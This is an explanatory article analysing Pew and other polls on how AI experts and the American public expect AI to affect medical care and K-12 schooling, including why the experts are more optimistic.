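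Opinions also depended on the task and on whether a person checks the result. Yam and colleagues found that 78% were open to AI translating for a patient, though two-thirds of those wanted a human to do a final review. For insurance claims, 46% wanted AI to have no part in decisions, and 5% would let AI decide alone. The 2024 question about "medical care" covered all of these uses, so two people could give different answers because they were thinking of different tasks.

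Pew had also asked the question about health outcomes in 2022, and the overall result had hardly changed. But the share expecting worse outcomes rose from 29% to 45% among adults under 30, while the share expecting better outcomes rose by eight points to 42% among those aged 65 and over. The share expecting worse outcomes also rose by 12 points among Black adults and 11 points among Hispanic adults.

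These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, when 44% expected a positive effect and 19% a negative one, because Pew asked different questions. In 2024, it asked about AI's effect on medical care as a whole over 20 years and let people answer "not sure" or "equally positive and negative". In 2026, it asked about patients' health, and almost everyone chose better (37%), worse (36%) or little difference. Many who would have been unsure in 2024 had to choose another answer. Pew also didn't survey experts in 2026, so we don't know whether the gap between them and the public has grown or shrunk.

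### AI in schools

The experts disagreed with each other more about education than about medicine. Among the men, 68% expected a positive effect on K-12 education, compared with 42% of the women. Only about 110 women were in the half-sample that answered, so their figure could be off by about nine points by chance, which is too little to explain the 26-point gap.

The public was also more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of teaching jobs over the next 20 years, at 43% compared with 31% of the experts. Little difference was expected by 53% of the experts and 32% of the public. Because a fifth of the public was unsure, excluding unsure respondents widens the gap, with 54% of the public and 32% of the experts expecting fewer teaching jobs. Pew put this question to the half of the sample that did not rate AI's effect on education, so we can't tell whether the people who expected fewer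 teaching jobs also expected AI to harm education.

Newer surveys of the public suggest growing opposition. PDK International (2025), which has polled Americans about public schools every year since 1969, asked the same question about uses of AI in 2024 and 2025. Support for teachers using it to prepare lesson plans fell from 62% to 49%, and support for AI tutoring fell from 65% to 60%. Education Week (2025) reported that the 2025 survey included 1,005 adults and that a new polling organization ran it. With so small a sample, the five-point fall for tutoring could be mostly chance. The 13-point fall for lesson plans is less likely to be chance, though the change of pollster may have contributed to it.

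In March 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on education, but that they were divided about health care. An NBC News poll in September found that most Americans thought AI was doing more harm than good in schools, according to WOAI's *Most Americans Think AI Is Doing More Harm Than Good In Schools* (2026). A growing number also thought schools that avoid AI would serve students better than schools that embrace it. Neither poll repeated Pew's question about the next 20 years, but Quinnipiac, like Pew, found Americans more negative about AI in education than in medicine, and NBC's results agree with Pew's on education.

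In a fall 2025 survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 64% of teenagers use chatbots, though only about half of parents say that their teenager does. Angelo's *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (2026) reports that 54% of the teenagers had used AI for help with schoolwork. The figure was 26% in 2024 and 13% in 2023, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026), but the earlier surveys asked only about ChatGPT, so part of the increase comes from the broader question.

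These numbers don't measure whether students learn more or less. A correct diagnosis helps a patient even if AI makes it, but a student who copies a correct answer from a chatbot may learn nothing. Yam read out to 80,000 Hours a comment from a teacher who had answered one of Pew's surveys. The teacher wanted children to develop their own curiosity and problem-solving skills, and feared that AI would spare them the struggle that learning takes. Such concerns could explain why even the experts were less hopeful about schools than about medicine. Yam also mentioned hopes for AI in education, such as a tutor available at any hour and translation for students still learning English.

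### Why the experts were more hopeful

Part of the gap arises because a far larger share of the public than of the experts answered "not sure." Yam compared people who give this answer to undecided voters. Leaving them out, as with elections and news, raises the share who were positive about medical care to 53% of the public and 87% of the experts. Even if every unsure member of the public had answered positively, the public's figure would have reached only 61%, 23 points below the experts' original 84%.

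The expert sample included more men than women, which accounts for a little more of the gap. On medical care, 89% of the male experts and 72% of the female experts expected a positive effect, so equal numbers of men and women would have lowered the overall figure from 84% to about 80%. On education, the same adjustment lowers it from 61% to 55%. The next table shows how much the two corrections narrow the gap, assuming that male and female experts were equally likely to be unsure.

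| Gap between experts and public in positive answers | Medical care | K-12 education |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 40 points | 37 points |
| Leaving out the unsure | 34 points | 34 points |
| Also counting male and female experts equally | 30 points | 28 points |

Gender can't explain much of the remaining gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 72% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 54% of men and 34% of women in the public.

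The experts differed from the public in other ways that probably matter more. Among the experts, 86% had postgraduate education and half were Asian. Yam and colleagues found that adults with more education, adults with higher incomes and Asian adults were all more likely to expect AI to improve patients' health than to damage it. The difference by income was especially large, with 55% of upper-income adults expecting better outcomes, compared with 25% of lower-income adults. That 30-point difference is as wide as the gap on medical care that remains in the table. Comparing the experts with adults of similar education and background would probably show a smaller gap, but we can't calculate it from the published figures.

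Experience is another possible explanation. By 2024, 98% of the experts had used a chatbot, compared with 33% of the public. Among those who had used one, 61% of the experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Yam suggested that experts notice AI in more places and so have more examples to judge it by. McClain and colleagues found that 79% of the experts thought Americans interact with AI at least several times a day, while 27% of the public said they did so themselves.

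But more use doesn't reliably make people more hopeful. Younger adults use AI more than older adults do, and they have become the more pessimistic group about its effect on patients' health. People also learn little from using a chatbot about how well AI reads a scan. Experience could still matter if it includes understanding how the systems work and how fast they are improving, but few people learn this from using a chatbot.

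The experts also had a personal stake in AI, and 76% expected it to benefit them more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Yam pointed out that they work in the field, and agreed with her interviewer that people who thought AI was harmful might have left it. If so, the sample would lean toward optimists even if self-interest didn't affect anyone's answers.

Two results suggest that the experts' stake in AI does not fully explain their optimism. Experts at private companies were only somewhat more likely than those at universities to expect AI to be good for the country (63% versus 55%), though academics also have careers and research funding at stake. Most experts also expected AI to harm elections and news, whereas self-interest alone should have made them hopeful about everything.

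The survey can't separate the effects of knowing about AI from those of having a stake in it, because Pew selected experts whose work gives them both. A pollster could separate the two by surveying people who understand AI well but don't earn their living from it. It would also be useful to survey doctors and teachers.
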